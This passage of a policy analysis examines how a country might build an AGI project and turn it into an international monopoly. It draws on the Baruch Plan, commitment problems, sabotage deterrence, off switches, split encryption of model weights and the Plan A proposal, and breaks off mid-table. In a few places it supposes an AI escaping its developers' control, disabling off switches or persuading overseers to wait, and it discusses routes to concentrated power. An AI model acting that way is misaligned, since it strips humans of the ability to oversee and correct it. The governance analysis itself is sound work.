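A government could create a national project by merging its country's leading AI companies or directing them through contracts. To turn the project into an international monopoly, the government would have to gain a lead over other countries and then transfer parts of the project to a body that several governments share.

A national project could start sooner than a shared one because no foreign government has to agree to it. The hard part is opening it to other countries later, because the government then has to give up part of a valuable lead.

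### What the leader would transfer

| Transfer | What partners gain | Whether the leader can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A share of the costs and the income | Yes, while the project is on its territory |
| Votes | A say in decisions, perhaps a veto | Yes, by breaking the treaty and ignoring them |
| Sites | Data centres they could seize or switch off | Only by force, or by waiting for the chips to become outdated |
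| Model weights | The ability to run the system themselves | No, though newer models make the copy less valuable |
| Training methods | The ability to build the next system themselves | No |

A partner with only shares and votes depends on the leader's good behaviour, as the allies in Belfield's partnership would. A partner that hosts a data centre is in a stronger position, but chips age quickly, so a leader that stopped sending new ones would regain most of its advantage within a few years.

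Once the leading country gives a partner a copy of its model's weights, it cannot take them back, and the partner has no way to check that the leader has deleted its own copy. Suppose the United States moved its best model to an international laboratory in Geneva and promised not to keep a copy. Inspectors could search every known American data centre and still miss one stored on a few disks.

A cautious leader would therefore share ownership first and the model weights last, but the early transfers would do little to reassure its partners. American officials faced the same difficulty in 1946, when they had to decide in what order to give up uranium, factories and bombs.

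### What the United States promised Britain and Canada

Britain started the first concerted programme to build an atomic bomb, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). It later paused the programme and joined the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner, but it could have had better terms. In October 1941 President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, but the British thought they were ahead and responded coolly. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking them, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, urged Churchill to merge the programmes while Britain still had a contribution to make. "Soon we shall have little or none," he wrote. American officials needed British help less and less, and in January 1943 they cut back the information they shared.

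Churchill got cooperation restored that August in the secret Quebec Agreement. Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on its secrets. Britain let the American president decide its postwar commercial rights. Canada, which supplied and refined uranium, got a seat on the committee that supervised the joint work. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. President Truman also promised Britain and Canada full cooperation in November 1945.

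Congress ended the collaboration by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The law, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain and Canada. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early that year had made Congress more worried about leaks, and most members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the agreement.

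Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Congress changed the law. Britain had joined the American project before there was a working weapon and had contributed people and ideas, but its rights depended on secret promises by two presidents. A country joining an American AI project would be safer with terms approved by Congress.

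### An international owner

While Congress was closing the programme to allies, the State Department was planning to open it to the whole world. In January 1946 it set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, to prepare for negotiations at the UN. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was also a member. After seven weeks the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

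The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could enforce a ban on atomic weapons while each country kept its own nuclear industry. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. It would also do research on explosives, so that no country could surprise it with a new weapon. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors.

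International ownership would also have made cheating easier to spot. If countries could mine uranium for power stations, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out what the uranium was for. The consultants' plan would have made any national uranium mine illegal, whatever its purpose. An AI monopoly would have the same advantage over looser rules, because an inspector who found a large unapproved training run would not need to know what the model was for.

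Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries in a "strategic balance". A UN guard could not stop a great power from seizing the plants on its territory, but other countries would have similar plants on theirs. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), reports that the consultants thought a country that seized its plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. A country that seized a data centre with a working model inside could use the model without such a delay.

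The consultants did not want to specify stages for the American handover because they thought this would imply distrust of other countries. Acheson's committee insisted on stages. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator, pointed out that the United States had demobilised much of its army while the Soviet Union had kept a large one, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger.

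The report therefore proposed that the authority take control of raw materials first, then factories, and finally explosives. The United States would release its knowledge at a similar pace. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed for negotiations could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The report left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

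### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Truman soon regretted the choice. Baruch made several changes to the plan before presenting it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a different plan five days later.

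| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them under supervision | Countries keep them |
| Plants that can make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| First step | International control of raw materials | A survey of resources, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
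| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once controls work, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment for cheating | Not covered | Immediate, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The argument about the veto got the most attention. Baruch thought a cheating country might have a bomb in as little as three months, leaving no time for debate in the Security Council. Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed adding punishments because they considered them unworkable. The American position was also awkward because the United States had wanted a veto for itself when governments wrote the UN Charter a year earlier. As Wu explains, American officials would not let other countries order American forces into a war.

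The veto may not have mattered much in practice. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real punishment would be war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe call the veto "probably strategically worthless" for this reason.

The order of the steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits while the United States gave up almost nothing. Once the United States had that information, it could abandon the process and lose little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

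Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault because it dealt with enforcement only after the ban had taken effect, according to OSTI's *international control*, from a US Energy Department history. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone inspected the Soviet Union.

On 30 December the commission voted by ten to none for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that this vote took place in the commission, not in the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe place it. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the majority achieved nothing. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

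### Four explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet cables that Holloway examined show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with inspectors. However, Holloway doubts that Stalin expected or wanted an agreement. Offering a plausible alternative was a good way to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

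Other historians put more weight on the American terms. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. By then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They may also have missed a chance to bargain in 1947, when the Soviet Union suggested that the control body could decide some matters by majority vote and the Americans did not explore the offer.

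But softer American terms would probably not have been enough, because the Soviet Union also rejected international ownership, which was the consultants' idea rather than Baruch's.

The order of steps was a real problem, because as long as one country had bombs and the other did not, any order left one of them exposed during the transition. In December 1945 the State Department had tried to loosen the sequence with a plan that let later stages begin before earlier ones were complete. One side still has to go first under such a plan, though smaller or overlapping steps can reduce what each side risks at any moment.

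Verification was just as difficult. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme, inspectors would have needed to travel almost anywhere in the country, and they would have learnt which sites to bomb. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because several American generals wanted to attack them before they could build atomic weapons. They agreed to periodic inspections of declared plants but did not want inspectors stationed in the country. Inspectors of AI projects would create a similar risk if they learnt where a country's data centres were or how its researchers trained models.

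Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, so removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, or equal military power on both sides. They also warn that this is a single case, and that AI is probably harder to monitor than nuclear technology and depends far more on private companies.

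Of the four explanations, sequence and verification are the most worrying for an AI project. A future American or Chinese leader may be much more willing to cooperate than Stalin or Truman was, but any leader who offers to share with a rival will have to decide who gives something up first and how to verify that they have.

### Before the lead or after it

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb project suggests that partners should join early. In 1941 it could have had a nearly equal partnership with the United States, but two years later it had to ask for access and accept American terms on commercial use.

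Part of the reason is that a country will want a larger share of a joint project as its chance of winning alone rises. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building AGI first, and the winner would take everything. Each might trade that gamble for a guaranteed half share. If one of them later has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will want something like 90 per cent of the shared project, and the other will have little to bargain with.

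However, early bargains can fail because both sides are too optimistic. If each country thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, their estimates add up to 120 per cent, and no division will satisfy both unless they dislike risk enough to settle for less. The British made roughly this mistake in 1941. American and Chinese officials could make it now, since each side can point to a measure on which its own companies look strong.

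Inviting partners later has some advantages. The project can begin without a treaty, the partners can see what they are joining, and a leader that feels secure may be more generous. The United States was well ahead when it founded Intelsat, but it also needed foreign ground stations. In 1946 it needed only restraint from the Soviet Union. An AI leader's position would be closer to that of the United States in 1946, unless it still depended on other countries for chips.

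How long a leader expects its lead to last may matter more than how large the lead is. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and they were nearly right. Their forecast was a reason to share the bomb early, while sharing was still worth something to other countries. Most American officials were more confident. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared American industry to a car and Soviet industry to an oxcart. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, seven years after it ended.

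Partners would also have less time to organise if the government took over a private AI project late. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says that a government would probably step in if a company were about to build AGI, and that the resulting national project would be set up in haste and without foreign partners. Other countries could still threaten war or a chip embargo at that point, but this would be far more dangerous than negotiating over shares beforehand.

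A government could compromise by writing the terms of entry into the law that creates its national project. The law might reserve 40 per cent of the shares for named allies and give them votes from a fixed date. Congress could repeal the law, but only by voting publicly to break a well-known promise. The allies would also get the promise while they could still refuse to supply the project. The law would reassure China less, because China might reasonably doubt that any American law would protect it (political scientists call this the commitment problem).

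### How rivals might respond

A national project could also provoke the countries it hoped to admit later. After the Manhattan Project succeeded, the bombing of Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to speed up its atomic bomb programme and Britain to restart its own.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, especially if it might disable their nuclear weapons. The two countries could attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in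 the hope of keeping the war limited.

A government could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not know what it was doing, did not understand why it mattered, or thought they could win the race themselves. The project would be too big to hide, and the second possibility contradicts the assumption that governments understand the technology. If rivals thought they could win, the race would be close, so the United States might lose it.

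A country that won the race to build advanced AI would still be in danger. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy the country that built it if its developers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that informed governments should prefer no race at all to racing alone and winning.

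They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country might get 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A country should then hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 4 points instead, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Inspections could prevent a race in a trust dilemma, because each side only needs to be confident that the other is holding back.

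The argument depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman make only for the sake of argument. Rivals may not believe that superintelligence is close, or they may decide that attacking a nuclear power is worse than falling behind. After 1945 the Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly with its own bomb programme rather than an attack. The talk of attack came from the side with the monopoly, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe support for it from generals, journalists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. One reason the United States did not attack is that it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. Another is that it knew little about where the Soviet sites were, whereas the largest AI data centres are much easier to find.

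If Katzke and Futerman are right, a promise to open a national project later would do little to calm rivals. Before the project took the lead, they would have to decide whether to race, steal or attack, without knowing whether the leader would keep its word. Inviting them to inspect the project from the beginning would be more reassuring, even if they had to wait for votes or shares.

Hadshar and Tom Davidson are less certain that a national project would make the race worse. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they say it probably would, but stress how unsure they are. They point out that pooling America's chips could buy time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan. And if a government had created the project to beat China, its politicians would find a pause difficult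 to defend.

Hadshar and Davidson object mainly to the concentration of power. A single project would work closely with the president and have no rival able to expose its misconduct, so a small group could more easily use it to seize control. They tentatively conclude that centralising Western development would do more harm than good. They had seen no checks and balances strong enough to constrain a project once it had become very powerful.

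Foreign partners with real votes could provide one of those checks, but on this route they would join only after power had become concentrated. Until then, the government could limit the project to initial training and safety tests, as Forethought suggests, and require it to share models almost as good as its best with private companies. Those companies would adapt the models and sell access to them. If foreign companies could buy access on the same terms, other countries would get some of the benefits before they had any say in running the project.

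### Whether anyone has such a project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. As of December 2026, no government is known to have such a program. The best models in both the United States and China still come from competing companies, and the US government does not direct their frontier training.

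The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, but people sometimes mistake it for an American national project to develop advanced AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to use AI on it for research in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and biotechnology. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

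The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. It does not merge AI companies, take ownership of their models or stop anyone from training a rival system. It could still make a national project easier to start, because it gives the government computing power, specialised data and experience of working with all the leading developers at once.

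## What bargain could a country with a decisive lead offer the rest?

A national project that got far enough ahead would no longer need other countries' money, chips or consent. Its government could offer to share the benefits of its AI with countries that agreed to stop building frontier AI. If every rival accepted, the leader would have a monopoly without having merged with anyone. The monopoly would be international only if the rivals also got some control over it, and most proposed offers would give them little or none.

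### How large a lead would be decisive?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. A country with such a lead wouldn't have to use it that way, but every other country would have to live with the possibility that it might.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a fairly short lead in AI might be decisive. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than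 a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. A lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and mass-produce interceptors. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei thinks nuclear deterrence might still work, but that the stakes are too high to rely on it. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in 2024. A leading country that destroyed 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack would still face about 30, so the attack and its missile defences together would have to work almost perfectly.

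### How the first project could end up governing the world

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the obvious choice is to have an AGI obey its project's governing board. If the AGI quickly builds superintelligence, that will obey the board too. The board might then be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. For a time at least, it would be a world government in practice, and it could choose whether to give power back to other countries.

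The likelihood of this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project can do without outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows any of these yet, and that a fast, long and concentrated intelligence explosion is possible.

How far a leading country pulls ahead depends on how much AI speeds up its research. Suppose a rival is eight months behind when the speed-up begins. If research becomes ten times faster, the leader will make 80 months' worth of ordinary progress before the rival reaches the same point. If research becomes only 50 per cent faster, the leader will make 12 months' worth, which is a useful lead but far short of world domination.

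A project that still needs Taiwanese chips or Dutch chipmaking machines has to keep its suppliers friendly. A company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own state can monitor it and take it over. A single country's project might have to share its model weights if other countries threatened war or a chip embargo. A group of countries would be harder to threaten, because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer opponents outside. Allies who joined a project to restrain its leader would therefore also make the project harder for other countries to resist.

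### What the leader might offer

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option.

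He would not offer a treaty earlier, because he thinks it would collapse. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by cheating only a little.

Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries without the bomb promised not to build one and got help with civilian nuclear energy. That bargain has held fairly well, but it never disarmed a rival. The Soviet Union and China already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty let both keep them. Aschenbrenner would be asking China for a concession that the United States never won from the Soviet Union.

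In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead by securing the chip supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support, until its adversaries were isolated and better off giving up the competition. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the benefits as a sweetener and points out that Amodei would also use the technology against autocracies.

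This second purpose weakens the offer. Aschenbrenner would at least promise to leave the Chinese government alone. By January 2026, Amodei wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His chapter on the danger of AI-enabled dictatorship offered rivals no benefits and instead proposed that a coalition with the best AI contain autocracies. He also considered the possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI existed. Chinese leaders who read this would have good reason to doubt a promise of noninterference from anyone who agreed with him. His position softened somewhat by September, when he suggested that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI.

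The physicist Max Tegmark objects to the whole approach, warning in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that if the United States races China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". A leader can share the benefits of superintelligence only if it can control superintelligence, and a race gives it less time to learn how.

MacAskill's offer is the most detailed. Countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to models, trade, some equity, a promise to respect their sovereignty, and what Forethought calls a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". China could also buy shares and some votes. However, under the draft treaty the project's members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is "in good standing", and China could lose its benefits in such a vote even if it had kept every rule.

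### Why a rival might refuse a good offer

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why countries fight, given that war is expensive and both sides would usually do better by agreeing beforehand to the division they expect it to produce. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is becoming much stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court can enforce that promise, so the weaker country may decide to fight while it still has a chance.

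Here is an example with invented numbers. Everything the two countries care about is worth 100 points. If the rival resists now, through sabotage or war, it has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the leader and taking all 100 points. If it fails, the leader takes them. Either way, each country loses 15 points from the conflict. The leader offers the rival a permanent share of 35 points if it stops competing. If the leader breaks this promise once its lead is decisive, the rival will be left with 2.

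| Outcome (invented payoffs) | Rival | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| The rival resists now | 25 | 45 |
| The rival accepts and the leader keeps its promise | 35 | 65 |
| The rival accepts and the leader breaks its promise | 2 | 98 |

Both countries do better if the leader makes the promise and keeps it than if they fight. But the rival has to trust the leader, and in this example it should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 70 per cent likely to keep its word. At that probability, accepting is worth just over 25 points, about the same as resisting.

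The leader could offer more, but it would not go above 55 points, because it could get 45 by fighting. Even at 55, the rival would need to be about 43 per cent confident that the leader would keep its promise, so no offer would work if its confidence were lower. A generous offer would not show that the leader was honest either, because a leader that planned to cheat could promise 55 points as easily as 35.

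Delivering part of the offer early would help more. If the leader handed over 20 of the 35 points immediately and the rival could keep them whatever happened, the rival would need to be only about 33 per cent confident of receiving the rest. But it is hard to find something suitable to hand over. A leader with superintelligence might be able to take back money, territory or data centres. It could not take back model weights, but these would help the rival compete again.

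Resisting also becomes less worthwhile for the rival over time. If its chance of stopping the leader fell from 40 to 20 per cent over a year, resisting would be worth only 5 points, and soon afterwards it would be worth less than surrender. Aschenbrenner would wait until roughly this point to make his offer. China would probably accept almost anything by then, but it could also foresee this and act first. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

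The rival would want the leader to stop training during the talks, since every month of progress would weaken the rival's position. The leader would want to continue, and might suspect the rival of negotiating only to gain time. MacAskill's draft treaty has a similar weakness, because it allows the permanent terms to be settled as late as five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

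Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), like Katzke and Futerman, think that rivals would act before a lead became decisive. Any country that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which might deter it from trying. The three authors consider such sabotage relatively easy. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

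A leader would have to offer more if its rival could sabotage it with little loss to itself. Suppose that in the example the rival could use a covert cyberattack with the same 40 per cent chance of success, and would lose only 3 points by launching it instead of 15. Resisting would then be worth 37 points, so the rival would turn down an offer of 35 even if it trusted the leader completely.

Whether this would keep the peace is less certain. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on radar and satellites that can detect a missile launch. Nobody has an equally clear signal that a training run is about to produce superintelligence, and experts would probably disagree about it. A rival could attack an ordinary project by mistake, or wait too long. If sabotage only delays a project, the rival would have to keep repeating it against an angrier and better defended country.

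If deterrence did work, no country would get a decisive lead, so none could offer the sort of bargain Aschenbrenner has in mind. Countries would have to negotiate as near-equals.

### Could the leader tie its own hands?

Powerful countries have sometimes made their promises more believable by joining institutions that limit what they can do. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. A victor can dominate the weaker countries, abandon them, or build institutions that give them a say and make its own behaviour more predictable. In Ikenberry's account, the United States mostly dealt with its allies after 1945 through such institutions, including NATO and the new economic organisations. It gave up some freedom of action, and in return its allies accepted an international order that would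 keep favouring it after its lead shrank. He argues that democracies are better at making such bargains because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

Ikenberry's theory explains Intelsat rather well, but it gives less reason to expect restraint from a country that leads in superintelligence. A victor limits itself partly because it expects to become relatively weaker, and a leader in AI might not expect that. A victor also finds it easier to work with willing partners than to coerce them, but robots and surveillance could make coercion easy. The AI leader's partners would also find it harder to monitor a secret project controlled by a few people than to follow debates in Congress.

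Even in ordinary conditions, institutions do not always hold a superpower back. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval, and France and Germany could not stop it. The institutions of 1945 reassured America's allies and the enemies it had defeated, but the Soviet Union, its main rival, stayed outside most of them.

MacAskill therefore adds physical restraints to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it has AGI. The data centres would be in several founding countries, with half the computing power in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches.

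The Cold War offers a rough precedent. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that would launch only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Britain could therefore veto the launch of those missiles, but not of missiles in the United States. An off switch would have the same limit if the leader had secretly copied the model to a data centre without one.

Off switches would be most useful before superintelligence existed, when an ally could still halt a training run that it thought the leader was about to misuse. Afterwards, the allies would have to notice a betrayal and act before the AI disabled the switches or persuaded them to wait. China would have no switch, because only founders get them. MacAskill's safeguard would therefore make the leader's promises more credible to its allies but do little to reassure China, which has the most reason to doubt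 them.

His other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them requires six to agree. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, based on geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through any single point. If the secret number is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, someone with one point learns nothing about it, but any two people with different points can work it out. To require six people, Shamir's method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Because the weights are enormous, the founders would probably use this method to divide only the short key that decrypts them.

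This would protect a stored model very well. A model in use is harder to protect, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it, and whoever controls the building may find a way to copy them. Special chips that decrypt data only internally would help. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible". A leader that still had half of the project's chips could also train a replacement if its engineers remembered how they built the original.

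A leader with superintelligent AI might therefore get around each of these restraints. A limit built into the AI itself is the most likely to survive. MacAskill's draft treaty suggests rules to stop the system from being loyal to any single country or person. If rivals could confirm that the AI would refuse an order to attack them, they would no longer have to trust the leader's government. But they would need to inspect how the project trained the system, and nobody can yet prove from such an inspection how a superintelligent system would behave.

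### A deal before anyone wins

Governments could avoid much of the commitment problem by reaching an agreement while neither side can dominate the other. The most detailed plan for doing so is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Its recommendation, "Plan A", is told as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to the group, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

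Under Plan A, companies would have to make all their AI research public so that dozens of developers in several countries could catch up with the leaders. The plan would therefore not create a monopoly on development, but the two governments would jointly control the supply of advanced chips.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The governments would order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, then move them to sites that the other country could inspect. The forecasters estimate that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. Both countries would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when the systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people. They would then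 pause and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Each country could also destroy the other's AI chips if it was willing to lose its own, an arrangement the forecasters call mutually assured compute destruction. In terms of the earlier example, neither country would ever reach the point where breaking its word was worth 98 points.

The missing 1.5 per cent of chips could still be a large number. If China had the equivalent of ten million H100s (another invented figure), it could hide the equivalent of 150,000. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier for the European laboratory, these could repeat the training of Grok 4 almost four times a year. Plan A also depends on the claim that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project puts the hidden project's chance of victory below 10 per cent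 and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. One reader replied that China might gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States.

The delay can't last indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. The deal might also collapse. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026.

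### Would both countries sign?

Alexander gives two reasons why China might accept Plan A. Its worries about AI resemble American ones, including social disruption and a possible threat to human survival, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But a tie is also the best reason for the United States to refuse. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

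Even a favourable review on the blog Planned Obsolescence says that the United States would have to surrender much of its own lead and force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a separate proposal for postponing superintelligence, acknowledges that it too would sacrifice the American lead, but presents this as better than a race. American leaders could see the deal as a gain only if they agreed with the paper about the danger.

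China might not want an enforced tie either. Its models are only months behind, it leads in electricity generation and many kinds of manufacturing, and its leaders may expect to catch up without letting American inspectors into their data centres. The plan works best if both governments think China is behind but neither thinks the gap is large enough to settle the race.

Plan A also has no settled procedure for ordinary disagreements. Governments would ban a research practice if most of them thought it unsafe, giving more weight to countries with more bargaining power. If the United States and China disagreed, they would have to keep arguing or threaten to destroy each other's chips. The country whose economy relied less on AI would lose less by carrying out this threat.

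A reader who commented on the forecasters' announcement asked why American politicians would leave superintelligence in private hands if they became frightened enough of it to make a deal with China. They might take over the companies instead, which would lead back to a national project.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has since changed his mind about the order of events. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow them too. This is a better reason for going first than the MAGIC proposal gave. But the American lead would probably still narrow, because followers can catch up more easily when the leader slows down.

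The two governments have begun to talk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they still disagreed about international rules, but the next day Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would affect how armies use AI, but it would not limit the systems that either country trains.

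Chinese officials may also be taking the danger more seriously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to want a deal like Plan A, but also more reason to fear coming second.

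## How long would each route take, and is there enough time?

The guardrails that Trump and Xi discussed in November are a long way from a monopoly, and AI would keep improving while their governments negotiated anything stronger.

The founders need a political decision, an agreed text, ratification, money, a merger of developers, chips, and inspections that work, whichever route they take. They can work on some of these at the same time, so the least time they need is the length of the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

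### The critical path of each route

The table gives a range in months for each step. P marks a range based on how long it took to found earlier bodies, and E marks a rough estimate.

| Step | Crisis | Alliance | National project, then opened | Leader's bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | 0–2 P | 3–24 E | 1–12 E | 0–3 E |
| Agreed text | 5–11 P | 6–11 P | 6–34 P | 1–12 E |
| Ratification | 4–14 P | 0–14 P | 0–14 P | 0–14 E |
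| Funding | 2–12 E | 6–12 E | 3–12 E | Already spent |
| Consolidation | 1–12 E | 3–24 E | 1–12 E | Already done, if needed |
| Compute | 4–12 E | 12–24 E | 4–24 E | Already in place |
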